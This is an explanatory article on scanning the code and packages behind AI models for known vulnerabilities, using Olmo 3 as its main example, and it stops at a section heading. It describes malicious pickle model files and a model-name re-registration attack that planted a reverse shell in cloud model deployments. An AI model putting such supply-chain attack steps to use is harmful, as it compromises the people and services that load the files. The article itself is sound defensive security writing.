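# Scanning the code behind AI models for publicly reported vulnerabilities

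## What it means to scan the code behind a model

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by running training code on large amounts of data, and that code relies on software packages that other people wrote. Some of those packages have publicly reported security flaws. Upstream vulnerability scanning means tracing a model back to the code that made it, listing the packages that code used, and looking up each one in public records of known flaws. "Upstream" covers everything that went into making the model, but not the software that later loads the model and answers users' requests.

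The method comes from ordinary software security, where it is routine. When it is applied to models, each result still consists of a package, a version and the identifier of a reported flaw. However, the results need to be interpreted differently because a model rarely contains the software that produced it.

### One model from training to service

Olmo 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, announced on 20 November 2025 (Ai2, *Olmo 3*, 2025). It is a convenient example because Ai2 released the training code with the weights, whereas many developers release only the weights.

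Ai2 produced the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 by running a training script. Its *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*, the page that accompanies the weights, links to a code repository called OLMo-core and gives the command for starting the pretraining script. OLMo-core is a model-building repository, which holds the training, fine-tuning or conversion code for a model. The first stage of training used 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

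The script needs other packages, called dependencies, to run. Ai2 (2025) lists ten that version 2.4.0 of OLMo-core requires, including torch (the PyTorch library, which does the numerical work of training), requests (which fetches files over the web) and safetensors (which reads and writes weights files). These ten are direct dependencies because they are on OLMo-core's own list. A transitive dependency is a package that another dependency needs. For example, installing requests also installs urllib3, which is not on OLMo-core's list.

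The ten names leave out much of what was on the training machines. Ai2's *Installation* guide adds optional packages for particular functions, such as torchao for training with 8-bit numbers. The Python packages run on top of graphics-card drivers, libraries that let many processors exchange results, and a container image, which is a bundle of system files and installed libraries from which each machine starts. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts all of these as dependencies of the resulting model. It also includes the software that collects, filters and labels text before training, and each of those programs has its own packages. Its sample of AI projects had more than 11,000 transitive packages. The code behind a model may also be split between repositories. Ai2 keeps further fine-tuning code for Olmo in a second repository, open-instruct.

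Ai2 then publishes the model artifact, which consists of the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and any code packaged with them. For a larger related model, Olmo-3-32B-Think-DPO, Ai2 offers some small files, the smallest 186 bytes, and more than two dozen large ones, most just under 5 GB.

Safetensors is a common format for weights files. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation, the first 8 bytes give the length of a header. The header is structured text that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights. The format has no place for a copy of PyTorch, the requests library or the training script.

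Someone who wants to use the model then installs different software. Ai2's instructions for loading Olmo 3 7B require version 4.57.0 or later of transformers, a general library for running language models. An operator who wants to offer the model as a service can install vLLM or SGLang, which load the weights and answer requests over a network. OLMo-core also has a beta feature for generating text, but running the model doesn't require OLMo-core.

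Some packages are used in both training and serving. Developers use PyTorch to train the model, for example, and the usual serving software also runs on it. But different people install the two copies at different times, and the versions often differ. An ordinary scan of the operator's server will find a flaw in the operator's copy without anyone having to trace the model's history.

### How a model differs from a compiled program

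Developers of ordinary software usually compile the libraries it uses into the finished program or ship them alongside it. If an image-reading library has a flaw, every customer who receives a program with the affected version also receives the flaw.

A list of a program's components is therefore a good guide to its exposure. The standard form of this list is the software bill of materials (SBOM). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes it in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) as a nested inventory, a list of ingredients. The SBOM of a small website might list Flask 0.5, a package for building web applications, and beneath it Jinja2 3.0.2 and Werkzeug 2.0.2, which Flask needs. CISA notes that a developer can make an SBOM from source code before the program is built, and that analysis tools can extract one from the finished program. CISA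 also expects recipients to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if it concerns a component that is not in the SBOM.

Neither inference holds for a weights file, because the packages used to train the model stay on the training machines. Their closest counterpart in ordinary software is the compiler, which shapes a program without becoming part of it.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in the requests library that lets a hostile web server steal passwords. Any machine that ran OLMo-core with the affected version had that flaw. A person who downloads Olmo 3 7B does not receive it, because requests does not come with the weights. An intruder could still have used the flaw to get into the training system and alter the data or the weights, and the published weights would reflect the change. But that would take an attack, whereas a program compiled with a flawed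 library contains the flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it.

An investigator has to look outside the model artifact for a list of the packages involved, because examining the weights does not reveal them either. Cesarano and Monperrus write that a reader can work out the behaviour of "symbolic" artifacts, such as scripts and container images, from their contents, but that nobody can infer the behaviour of trained artifacts by inspection alone. They add that a developer who kept no record of a training run cannot recover that record by repeating the run, since two runs of the same procedure yield different weights.

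Weights generally contain no code, but there are exceptions. Older weights files often use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, and a pickle file can include instructions that run when someone loads it. Developers also sometimes package Python code with the weights. Both cases call for a separate scan of the artifact itself.

### Three kinds of scan

Scanning the model artifact means checking the distributed files and listing any suspicious contents. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page describes how the main hosting site for open models displays the imports in each pickle file, which are the outside Python functions the file would call on loading. A call to a function that runs system commands is suspicious in a file that should hold only numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on the site that ran malicious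 code on any machine that loaded them. There is much less to look for in a safetensors file, since loading one cannot run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page.

In static analysis, a tool reads source code without running it, compares it with a set of rules, and lists the lines that match a risky pattern. Lazarine, Pulipaka and colleagues used three such tools, with 277 rules in total, in *Collecting, Linking, and Assessing Machine Learning Open-Source Software*. Typical findings are a web connection with certificate checks switched off or a password left in the code. These tools can flag problems that nobody has reported before, but a flagged line may turn out to be harmless in context.

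Static analysers often label a finding with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of programming weakness. CWE-20, for instance, is improper input validation, which means that a program accepts data without checking it properly. The entry doesn't refer to a particular product or version, and thousands of unrelated programs could have the same weakness.

Finally, composition analysis checks a list of packages and their versions against vulnerability records and lists the matches, without examining how the code is written. Each record is a public entry that describes a known flaw and the versions it affects. A widely used tool for Python is *pip-audit*, from the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains Python's standard installation tools. For an installation with Flask 0.5, it prints two records. One of them, PYSEC-2018-66, describes a flaw in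 Flask versions before 0.12.3. By sending data in the wrong encoding, an attacker can make Flask use so much memory that the website stops responding. The tool also prints the version that fixes the flaw.

The same flaw has the number CVE-2018-1000656. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the shared numbering system for publicly reported flaws in particular products. GitHub keeps its own advisory on the flaw under a third number. Different databases can thus hold separate records of one flaw, usually linked by its CVE number. The description in the Python record also cites CWE-20, which identifies the type of mistake rather than this particular flaw in Flask.

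Composition analysis is narrow by design. PyPA states that pip-audit "analyzes dependency trees, not code", and warns users not to rely on it to defend against malicious packages. A report of no known vulnerabilities means only that the database it consulted has no matching record. In a Python forum thread, *Towards a `pip audit` subcommand for vulnerability analysis & management*, one of the people who worked on the tool said the biggest risk was that users would confuse an audit for known flaws with static analysis and expect it to protect them from undiscovered flaws.

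Upstream scanning is composition analysis applied to model-building repositories. Published studies often call the output of all three kinds of scan "vulnerabilities". For example, the 6.75 million vulnerabilities that Lazarine and colleagues report in their survey are warnings from static analysers. That figure cannot be compared with a count of CVE matches, because a project can have thousands of warnings and no package with a reported flaw, or the reverse.

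### Why an inventory for AI does not yet answer the question

Most of the work of an upstream scan would be unnecessary if every model came with a complete list of the packages used to make it. The natural place for such a list is an AIBOM, the AI counterpart of an SBOM, which is a machine-readable inventory of what a model or AI system is made from. An AIBOM for Olmo 3 7B could give the producer (Ai2), the licence (Apache 2.0), the name of the first-stage dataset (dolma3_6T-mix-1025) and a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

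In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance, called "SBOM for AI", on what an AIBOM should contain. Its seven groups of entries cover, among other things, the models, the datasets and the infrastructure. Software needed to deliver and run the system has its own entry. The packages and development frameworks the model depends on appear only among the examples of what a producer might put under "model description", alongside the model's limitations and ancestry. A producer could therefore follow the guidance in good faith and still leave out every package in the training code.

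This seems a significant omission for anyone interested in how a model was made, though an understandable one in a document mainly about systems in use. For now, an outside investigator generally has to reconstruct the list.

### The four steps of an upstream scan

1. Find the repository. The investigator starts from a published model and looks for the code that trained, fine-tuned or converted it. For Olmo 3 7B this takes a minute, because Ai2 links to OLMo-core on the model card. In general the two are apart: GitHub mainly hosts source code and Hugging Face mainly hosts weights, as Lazarine and colleagues point out, and a link between them exists only if somebody has written one.

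2. List the packages. The investigator needs every direct and transitive dependency with its exact version. Even OLMo-core's list falls short of that. It sets a minimum version for torch and for cached-path, and no version at all for the other eight packages. Release 2.4.0 also came out on 20 November 2025, while Ai2's published training log for the 7B model carries the date October 2025, so the code that ran on the cluster was presumably somewhat older.

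3. Match the records. A tool compares each package and version with one or more databases and returns the matches. An error in the second step passes straight into this one: with the wrong version of a package, the tool may report a flaw that was never on the training machines, or miss one that was.

4. Judge the match. The investigator asks whether the training code could execute the vulnerable part of the package at all (its reachability), whether an attacker could have got at it during training, and whether the same package also runs in the deployed service. The answers depend a great deal on the flaw. One that exhausts a machine's memory, like the one in Flask, might have interrupted a training run but would hardly have changed what the model learned. A flaw that let an outsider run commands on the machine where the weights were stored would be much more serious, even if the package never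 left that machine.

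## Finding the repository that built a model

Olmo 3 7B's model card links to its training code, but many models are harder to trace. Ben Lazarine, who led the survey of static-analysis warnings, said in a 2023 talk that the lack of training code on Hugging Face makes it hard to find a model's vulnerabilities from that site alone, according to Indiana University's summary of the talk.

Git is the usual tool for storing successive versions of a set of files, and each saved version, or commit, has its own identifier. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the models on Hugging Face are Git repositories. These repositories hold the models' weights and configuration, but an upstream scan needs a different one, the model-building repository, which is usually on GitHub.

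### Routes from a model to its code

**Links in the model card.** A link to a repository in a model card shows that the uploader associates the model with that code, but it doesn't prove that the code produced the weights. Uploaders write their own cards, and nobody has to check the cards by repeating the training.

Some links lead to a general library. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% of models descended from another model used the transformers library. A link to transformers would fit most of these models equally well, and it leaves out the script and settings used to make any one of them. Other links lead to an inference demo, a short program that loads the finished weights and produces output. The demo's dependency file lists what a user needs to run the model, so a scan of it may report flaws in packages that were never on the training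 machines.

Forks can also make a link misleading. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, and its owner can change it without affecting the original. The link may lead to an inactive fork that nobody used for training. Some developers train with a modified fork but link to the better-known original, which lacks the changes and any packages added to support them.

An investigator can rule out many wrong links by opening the repository. Training code has to read a dataset, adjust the weights and save them, and the repository should contain a configuration that matches the model's size. Ai2's card for Olmo 3 7B makes this easy to check because it gives the command that starts the training script. It also helps if the repository's README on GitHub links back to the model. If the README and the model card link to each other and one organisation controls both accounts, an outsider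 could not have created the connection alone.

**Links in a paper.** If the model card has no link to code, an accompanying paper may have one. The paper will normally also describe the model and its training data, which the investigator can compare with the code.

The paper may not describe this particular file. It may cover several models trained with different scripts, and the released code may only reproduce the evaluation. Other people upload converted or retrained versions of a published model and cite the original paper. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also copy the parent model's card, including the citation, so the paper leads to the parent's training code.

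**Base-model tags.** Hugging Face lets an uploader name a parent model in the model card's metadata. If a fine-tuned model has no link to code, a tool can follow this tag to the parent's page, look for a link there, and repeat until it reaches a model with no parent.

The tag proves only that the uploader says the model descends from that parent. The evidence is better for an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a parent model. PEFT, a common library for training adapters, writes the parent's name into the adapter's configuration file, so the entry normally comes from the training script rather than from someone typing it in later. But the entry may be the name of a folder on the developer's disk, which is useless to anyone else.

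Following the tags shows how the parent model was built, but not how the model was fine-tuned. It also misses models that contributed in other ways. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) describes how different developers reuse the same datasets at different stages, and how the outputs of one generative model can enter the training data of later ones. A model trained on another model's answers may share no weights with it, so there may be no parent to tag.

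**Model names in GitHub code.** A tool can also search GitHub for code that names the model. The Indiana team combined this method with links in model cards and README files.

In *Generate with CodeXHug*, Palombo, Di Sipio and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's Python repositories for the names of 17,760 popular models. They selected the models, which covered 13 task categories, from a June 2024 copy of Hugging Face's records, and used the task label to remove false matches. They found 7,325 of the models across 71,748 repositories.

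Palombo and colleagues set out to collect examples of models in use, and their results show that naming a model is weak evidence that a project trained it. The most popular models, such as GPT-2, each appeared in more than 800 projects. About 43.7% of the repositories used more than one model, and a few named over a hundred, including a tool for downloading models in bulk. Palombo and colleagues also warn that many projects are toys or mirrors of Hugging Face. Even a serious project may name a model it had no part in training. LlamaIndex, a framework for building applications on language models, is in the dataset because one of its benchmark files names a small text-matching model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2.

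The type of call helps distinguish code that built a model from code that only used it. In Hugging Face's libraries, `from_pretrained` loads a model and `push_to_hub` uploads one. A search for model A's name will return a script that loads A, trains it and uploads the result as model B. That script is good evidence of how someone built B, but no evidence of how anyone built A.

None of these signals is conclusive, so a tool should keep the evidence for each link it reports. AIROM, an open-source scanner for AI components in application code, records the file and line, the matching text, the detection method and a confidence score for each finding. Similar entries in an upstream scan would let readers distinguish a launch command on the developer's own model card from a name match in a stranger's script.

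### A model with three builders

The methods have to be used together when several people have worked on a model. In a hypothetical case, a hospital research group fine-tunes Olmo 3 7B to summarise discharge letters and publishes the result as an adapter. A volunteer merges the adapter into the parent's weights and then quantizes the merged model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a laptop. The volunteer uploads the result in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and a clinic downloads the file.

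| Stage | Who ran it | Code | Lead available to an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Ai2 | OLMo-core | Link and launch command on Ai2's model card |
| Fine-tuning | Hospital group | Its own script, with transformers and PEFT | Parent's name in the adapter's configuration; the script may be private |
| Merging and quantization | Volunteer | A merging script and llama.cpp's conversion tools | Base-model tag naming the hospital's model; perhaps a mention of llama.cpp |

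The investigator works backwards from the clinic's file. A tag on the volunteer's page leads to the hospital's model, and the adapter's configuration there leads to Ai2's model. Only the third page links directly to training code. A tool that stopped there and scanned OLMo-core would produce a reasonable list of packages for the earliest stage and nothing for the two later ones.

The later stages matter at least as much to the clinic. The volunteer's computer read and rewrote every weight in the file, so an intruder on that computer could have altered the model after Ai2 and the hospital had finished with it. The conversion script in llama.cpp also has its own Python dependencies. Since llama.cpp is a general tool, an investigator with a link to it would still need to know which version the volunteer ran and what else was installed on the computer.

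A mistake on any page can also make the model's history wrong. If the volunteer tagged Olmo 3 7B as the parent because it is better known, the hospital would disappear from the history. If the hospital never published its script, the tool can still identify the stage and its owner, but it should report the packages as unknown. Listing the parent's packages instead would give the clinic a list from the wrong machines.

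An AIBOM can record this history. *AI Models and Model Cards*, part of the guidance for the widely used inventory format CycloneDX, gives the example of a text-to-speech model whose "pedigree" entry names version 0.9.0 of a phoneme model as its ancestor. The entry links to the ancestor's model card and to its "formulation", which describes how the ancestor was made. If every owner in the chain filled in these entries, a tool could follow them without guessing.

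### The code as it stood on the training day

Developers keep changing their code after they have trained a model, so an investigator who has found the right repository must still choose which version to scan. The right version is the commit that the training machines ran, which the easiest tools do not provide.

GitHub, for example, will generate an SBOM for a repository on request. According to GitHub's *Generate an SBOM with the REST API* (2023), the file represents the latest commit on the main branch. In the current reference page, the request URL includes the repository's owner and name but has no place for a commit.

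Suppose a developer trained a model in March with a package that had a serious flaw, then raised the package's minimum version in June to get the fix. An SBOM generated in December would show the fixed version, so the scan would miss the flaw that was on the training machines. If the developer also added a new package in September for an unrelated feature, the scan would count a flaw in that package against the model, even though the model was trained without it.

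An investigator can download the repository with its full history and go back to the commit used to train the model. Sometimes a model card or training log identifies that commit. Otherwise the investigator has to estimate it from dates, and the model's upload date gives only the latest possible day. A long training run may also stop and restart on newer code, so that several commits were used. Developers sometimes run changes that they never commit, which the repository does not record.

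Even the exact commit would not identify the packages, drivers and system files on the training machines. OLMo-core leaves most of its package versions open, so the installer normally chooses the newest suitable version available that day. Two teams that install from the same commit a month apart can end up with different package versions. An outsider can use the date to narrow the possibilities, but needs evidence from the training machines to establish the versions, such as a saved list of installed packages or a signed record of the run.

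### Why a model's name is an unreliable identifier

Every route described so far begins with the model's name. On Hugging Face, this combines the owner's name and the model's name, as in Unit 42's example, AIOrg/Translator_v1. Two owners cannot have the same name at once, but an owner can take a name that another owner used earlier.

When an owner deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old account name. The new owner can then recreate the old model's full name and upload different files under it. A program that downloads the model by name alone will receive the new files. Unit 42 calls this Model Namespace Reuse.

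A transfer of ownership can lead to the same result with less warning. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the model's new address (code 307), so existing programs keep working. If the original owner later deletes its account and a stranger registers the name, the old name leads to the stranger's model instead. Programs run without interruption before and after this switch, whereas a simple deletion causes an error (code 404) until somebody takes the name.

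Unit 42 tested this on two commercial services. It checked the Hugging Face models offered in Google's Vertex AI and found several whose owner accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell, code that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to its container. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without owners and blocks their deployment.

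The researchers also found thousands of open-source repositories, including some well-known projects, that refer to names open to re-registration. The names appeared in default settings, example notebooks and model cards.

Reused model names affect upstream scanning in several places. An investigator who looks up a model that a company deployed last year may find a card written by someone who had nothing to do with that model, and any code link on the card would be the newcomer's. Base-model tags also identify models by name, so a tag that was correct when the uploader wrote it can later lead to a different parent. A training script that loads its starting weights by name may have received a substitute, and even a perfect list of the script's packages would not reveal it.

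Names are unreliable even without an attacker, because owners replace files without changing the name. Unit 42 recommends that developers either specify a commit when they load a model, which fixes the files they receive, or keep a copy in storage they control. An investigator should likewise record the commit of the model's own repository and a hash of the weights, and compare that hash with the deployed copy's. These steps identify the model under investigation, but the investigator still has to find the commit of the training code, which is separate.

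### What AIBOMs generated from model pages contain

A scanner would avoid much of this work if the leads were already machine-readable. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) reports how often they are. The researchers collected 2,942,466 public model records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. For each one they generated an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) with a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. According to OWASP, the tool takes a model's name, analyses the available information and arranges it in the CycloneDX format.

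| Information in the AIBOM | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Version-control link | 57,496 | 58.70% |
| Dataset | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Paper | 13,228 | 13.50% |
| Information about training | 0 | 0% |

The breakdown by task makes it hard to accept that well over half of these models have a link to their source code, although the first row appears to mean this and Erfan and colleagues interpret it that way. Of the 82,591 text-generation models, 42,147 (51%) had a version-control link. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 15,349 models for all other tasks and 15,349 links, so every model outside text generation had one.

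It is much more likely that the tool itself supplied many of the version-control links than that thousands of unrelated uploaders all documented their code. In the same set of AIBOMs, the description field was filled in for 99.99% of the models, but only 211 models had a description with any real content.

The CycloneDX standard would allow the "vcs" field to link back to a model's own Hugging Face page. CycloneDX's *External Resource Links* defines the field only as "Version Control System", with no requirement that the link lead to training code, and each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository. The field is more informative for ordinary Java packages. CycloneDX's *External References* explains that the CycloneDX plugin for Maven, a Java build tool, copies the source-code address that the developers declared in their project file. Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to declare the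 address of their training code.

Aetheris AI's *AI SBOM Generator API Documentation* does not settle the matter, because it covers a 2025 version of the OWASP tool that had no version-control field. That version's only external reference was the download location, which in the worked example was the Hugging Face page for DeepSeek-R1. The developers must have added the version-control field later, and Erfan and colleagues do not define what the newer version accepts. They caution that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. An automatic link to the model's page would explain the 100% figure, but not why half of the text-generation models lack a link.

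The 58.70% is therefore not a usable estimate of how many models an investigator could trace to their training code. The true share may be far lower. The Indiana team looked specifically for connections to GitHub and could link only around 9% of some 110,000 models in 2023.

The absence of training information from the AIBOMs needs the same caution. The fields for intended use and ethical considerations were also empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs, although model cards normally cover these topics. Uploaders who wrote about them, or about training, evidently did so in a form the tool did not pick up. D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues had similar trouble in *ALOHA* when they tested another generator on 312 models, because model cards are incomplete and follow no common format. A scanner that relied on the generated AIBOMs would miss details that a person could find by reading the card.

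The figures for papers and datasets look more trustworthy. Of the models with a paper reference, 64.93% had dataset information, compared with 35.35% of those without one. An investigator with many models to trace could reasonably start with the ones that have papers.

The tool's overall completeness score, which counts filled-in fields, is less helpful. It averaged 54.31 out of 100. The 269 models that shared the top score of 68.7 came mostly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and many were redistributed or quantized copies in GGUF format. Like the volunteer's file in the hospital example, such a copy can be several owners away from the code that trained it.

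## Listing the software a build depends on

Once an investigator has the right repository and commit, the next step is to list the packages the code used, with their exact versions. The four main places to look, roughly from strongest to weakest, are a lockfile, an image of the training container, a dependency file and the import statements in the code.

Developers usually write a dependency file, such as requirements.txt, by hand. It names the packages a project needs, often with a range of acceptable versions. An installation tool writes a lockfile, which records the exact version it chose for every direct and transitive dependency.

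### Four lists for one script

Suppose a university group trained an image classifier in December 2023. Beforehand, its members labelled photographs with a small web tool, a Python script called label.py. The script imports flask (which serves web pages), yaml (which reads settings files), cv2 (which opens and resizes images), numpy (which handles arrays of numbers) and os, which comes with Python. The dependency file has three lines:

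```
flask>=2.0.0
PyYAML
opencv-python==4.8.1.78
```

Nobody listed numpy, because opencv-python installs it as a dependency. The group also ran a setup script that installs a photo-cropping program directly from GitHub, and label.py runs that program as a separate command.

The table compares what the four sources would show. The versions of Flask and the packages it needs come from an example in Astral's *Resolution*, part of the documentation for uv, an installation tool.

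| Software | Lockfile | Container image | Dependency file | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 3.0.0 | 3.0.0 | 2.0.0 or later | Name only |
| PyYAML | 6.0.1 | 6.0.1 | Name only | Only as "yaml" |
| opencv-python | 4.8.1.78 | 4.8.1.78 | 4.8.1.78 | Only as "cv2" |
| numpy | 1.26.2 | 1.26.2 | Absent | Name only |
| Six packages that Flask brings in | Exact versions | Exact versions | Absent | Absent |
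| Photo-cropping program | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Python and operating-system packages | Absent | Exact versions | Absent | Absent |

The lockfile lists ten packages, the dependency file lists three, and the import statements name four. The classifier's own training script would add PyTorch and many other packages.

### Lockfiles and container images

*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares the lockfiles of seven installation tools, including Poetry and Pipenv for Python. Both record the version and a hash of each package file, so an investigator can confirm that a copy downloaded today is the same file.

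The researchers also looked for lockfiles in established GitHub projects, which had at least 42 stars, 10 contributors and 300 commits. Of the 314 projects that used Poetry, 83.8% had a lockfile in the repository, as did 25 of the 29 that used Pipenv. Lockfiles are probably less common in model-building code, because the sample left out Python projects that have only a requirements.txt. Only 49.3% of the Poetry projects had added a lockfile within six months of starting, so an investigator checking an early training commit may not find one.

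Even a lockfile from the right commit doesn't prove that the training machine had those versions. Pipenv's ordinary install command can choose newer versions and update the lockfile without warning. Poetry stops with an error if the lockfile conflicts with the dependency file.

A lockfile can also list versions that a build doesn't install. uv's lockfile covers several operating systems and Python versions. In one of Astral's examples, it lists numpy 1.24.4 for Python 3.8, 2.0.2 for Python 3.9 and 2.2.0 for later Python versions. A scanner that looked up all three would report on two versions that the build never installed.

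A container image is better evidence of what was on the machine because it holds the installed files. In the example, it is the only source that includes the cropping program. Scanners such as Syft can list an image's Python and operating-system packages.

The image can be hard to obtain because some developers publish only a Dockerfile, the instructions for building it. If the Dockerfile doesn't specify the exact version of every piece of software, running it again three years later produces a different image.

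An image also holds software unrelated to the model, such as a text editor. *Modelstamp* (2026), which describes a way to check a model's files and software environment before loading the model, warns against treating every installed package as equally relevant. An investigator should still list the unrelated packages and mark them as unrelated, since an intruder could have used a flaw in any of them to reach the weights.

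### How a version range becomes an exact version

If there is only a dependency file, the investigator has to work out which versions the installer would have chosen. An installer chooses versions with its resolver, which reads the project's requirements, then those of each package it selects, and searches for a set of versions that satisfies them all.

In an example from Astral, a project depends on two packages, foo and bar, both of which depend on a third, lib. Foo requires lib 1.0.0 or later and bar requires lib 2.0.0 or later, so the resolver must choose lib 2.0.0. Sometimes more than one combination works. Suppose foo 2.0.0 requires exactly lib 2.0.0 and bar 2.0.0 requires exactly lib 1.0.0, while the older versions of foo and bar don't depend on lib. The resolver can then choose the new foo with the old bar or the reverse, and the choice may vary between resolvers.

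Most choices are simpler, because uv takes the newest acceptable version by default. In Astral's example, given the line `flask>=2.0.0`, uv chose Flask 3.0.0 and installed six other packages. When set to prefer the oldest versions, it chose Flask 2.0.0 and five others, because that version doesn't need the blinker package. A wrong guess about one version can therefore add packages to the list or remove them.

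A resolver can't always read the requirements from a catalogue. According to PyPA's *More on Dependency Resolution*, pip cannot work out the full dependency tree in advance because downloading projects is slow. Instead it tries a version and backtracks if that version conflicts with another package. If a package comes only as source code, pip may have to build it to find its requirements. Astral gives the example of flash-attn, a package that speeds up the training of language models, whose past versions did not declare their requirements in a readable form and needed PyTorch to build. A scanner that never runs downloaded code could not find the requirements of those versions, so any list that included them would be incomplete.

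The resolver's output also depends on the date it is run. If an investigator resolved the group's dependency file today, opencv-python would stay at 4.8.1.78, but Flask and numpy would move to their newest releases. Numpy has since reached version 2, which does not work with that version of opencv-python, so the resulting list would describe an installation on which label.py could not have run.

*TimeMachine-bench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,145 repositories with this kind of failure. Their code worked with the package versions available on an earlier date but fails with later ones. To recreate the earlier installation, the benchmark uses a package index that hides every release after a chosen date. uv's `--exclude-newer` option does much the same by ignoring files uploaded after the date.

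Resolving as of the training day is much better than resolving as of today, but it has limits:

- The date filter in uv does not apply to packages that come directly from a Git repository, such as the group's cropping program.
- The investigator still needs to know the operating system and the Python version, since both can change the result.
- If a suitable version is already on the machine, uv normally keeps it. A cluster that someone set up in the summer may still have had the summer's versions in December.

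If a requirement sets no upper limit on the version, the date shows only the newest version the machine could have had, and the installed version may have been older.

That uncertainty often determines whether a scan finds a flaw. *PyPitfall* (Mahon and Hou, 2025) analysed 378,573 packages on PyPI, Python's main package index, and found that 4,655 require at least one dependency version with a known vulnerability. It also found that 141,044 packages allow a vulnerable version somewhere in their ranges. In those cases, the dependency file alone can't show whether a given installation was affected.

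### Guessing packages from import statements

Some repositories have no usable dependency file, so the investigator has to start from the import statements in the code. Imports can also fill gaps in an existing file. *An Empirical Analysis of the Python Package Index (PyPI)* (2019) notes that package metadata often omits dependencies, by accident or deliberately, for example because of licensing or size, so it extracted import statements from the source code. In the labelling example, numpy appears in the imports but not in the dependency file.

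*DockerizeMe* (2019) describes a tool for rebuilding the environment a piece of Python code needs. The tool parses the code and collects the name in each import statement. It then removes names that exist in a clean copy of Python, such as the standard module os. Finally, it looks up the packages that provide the remaining names and adds those packages' transitive dependencies.

Looking up the package is the weakest step because its name may differ from the name in the code. For example, yaml comes from PyYAML, and cv2 usually comes from opencv-python. A tool that assumes the names match may look up the wrong package or find nothing. Even a table of known pairs can't always identify the right package, because opencv-python-headless, a version without display windows, also provides cv2.

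Dotted import names are also hard to match to packages, because no general rule about where to cut the name works in every case. *Gistable* (2018), a study of whether short Python programs on GitHub will run, gives two examples. The statement `import kazoo.client` refers to the package `kazoo`, but `zope.interface` is itself the full name of a package.

Import statements also don't include version numbers, and a program may import a package only under certain conditions or load it by a name built at runtime. A list of imports is useful for choosing which packages to investigate further, but a vulnerability match based on it alone is little more than a guess.

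### Software that no list mentions

**Compiled libraries.** Python packages usually come as wheels, which are zip files that an installer unpacks. Many packages rely on libraries written in C or another compiled language, and packagers often put copies of those libraries inside the wheel. Neither a dependency file nor a lockfile lists these copies. *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata* (Larson, 2025) calls them phantom dependencies, a term from the security company Endor Labs.

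Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, uses the image-processing package Pillow as an example. Pillow's wheel contains a copy of libwebp, which reads a common image format. In 2023, attackers were already exploiting a serious flaw in libwebp (CVE-2023-4863), which could be reached through Pillow. When Larson scanned an installation with OSV-Scanner and Syft, neither tool detected the libraries inside Pillow. There are 16 of them, according to PEP 770, a Python standard.

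Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, found bundled libraries in only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages. But those packages affect 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies.

The researchers also built a tool to identify the copies. Packaging tools change a library's metadata but leave its program code unchanged, so the tool hashes the code and looks up the hash in a database of Linux packages. If there is no match, it tries to get the version from the library itself, often by calling its version function. The tool identified 73.4% of the copies, and 94.9% of those from projects with at least one CVE.

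The exact source matters because Linux distributors often fix a flaw without changing the library's main version number. For example, the network-analysis package igraph contains Red Hat's build of libxml2 2.9.1, and only Red Hat's longer version number shows which fixes that build includes. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared their tool with four others that ignore this distinction. For each of the four, at most 32.9% of the flaws it reported were actually present.

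PEP 770 offers a simpler solution by putting an SBOM inside the wheel. Larson reports in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that more than 300 projects on PyPI already do this. This should make future scans easier, but it doesn't help with scanning models trained with older wheels.

PyTorch uses Nvidia's CUDA libraries to run calculations on graphics cards. Depending on how the developer installed PyTorch, these libraries may be separate Python packages, which a lockfile would list, or they may be inside PyTorch's wheel or the container image. The driver that controls the card is normally installed on the host machine, not in the container image, so the investigator has to look for its version in a training log or ask whoever ran the cluster.

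Developers sometimes copy another project's code into their own instead of installing it. Pip, for example, contains copies of other Python packages. Larson found that only 11 of the 5,000 most popular packages use a common tool for managing such copies, but people install those 11 more than 50 billion times a month in total. Researchers who copy a folder from someone else's repository may not record where it came from or which version it was.

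**Setup scripts.** The group's cropping program is missing from three of the four lists because a shell script installed it. A person can see the command in the script, but many scanners look only for files with standard names. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of SBOM generators, mentions a project that kept its requirements in install.txt, where tools that expect requirements.txt can miss them.

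### Models and datasets downloaded during a run

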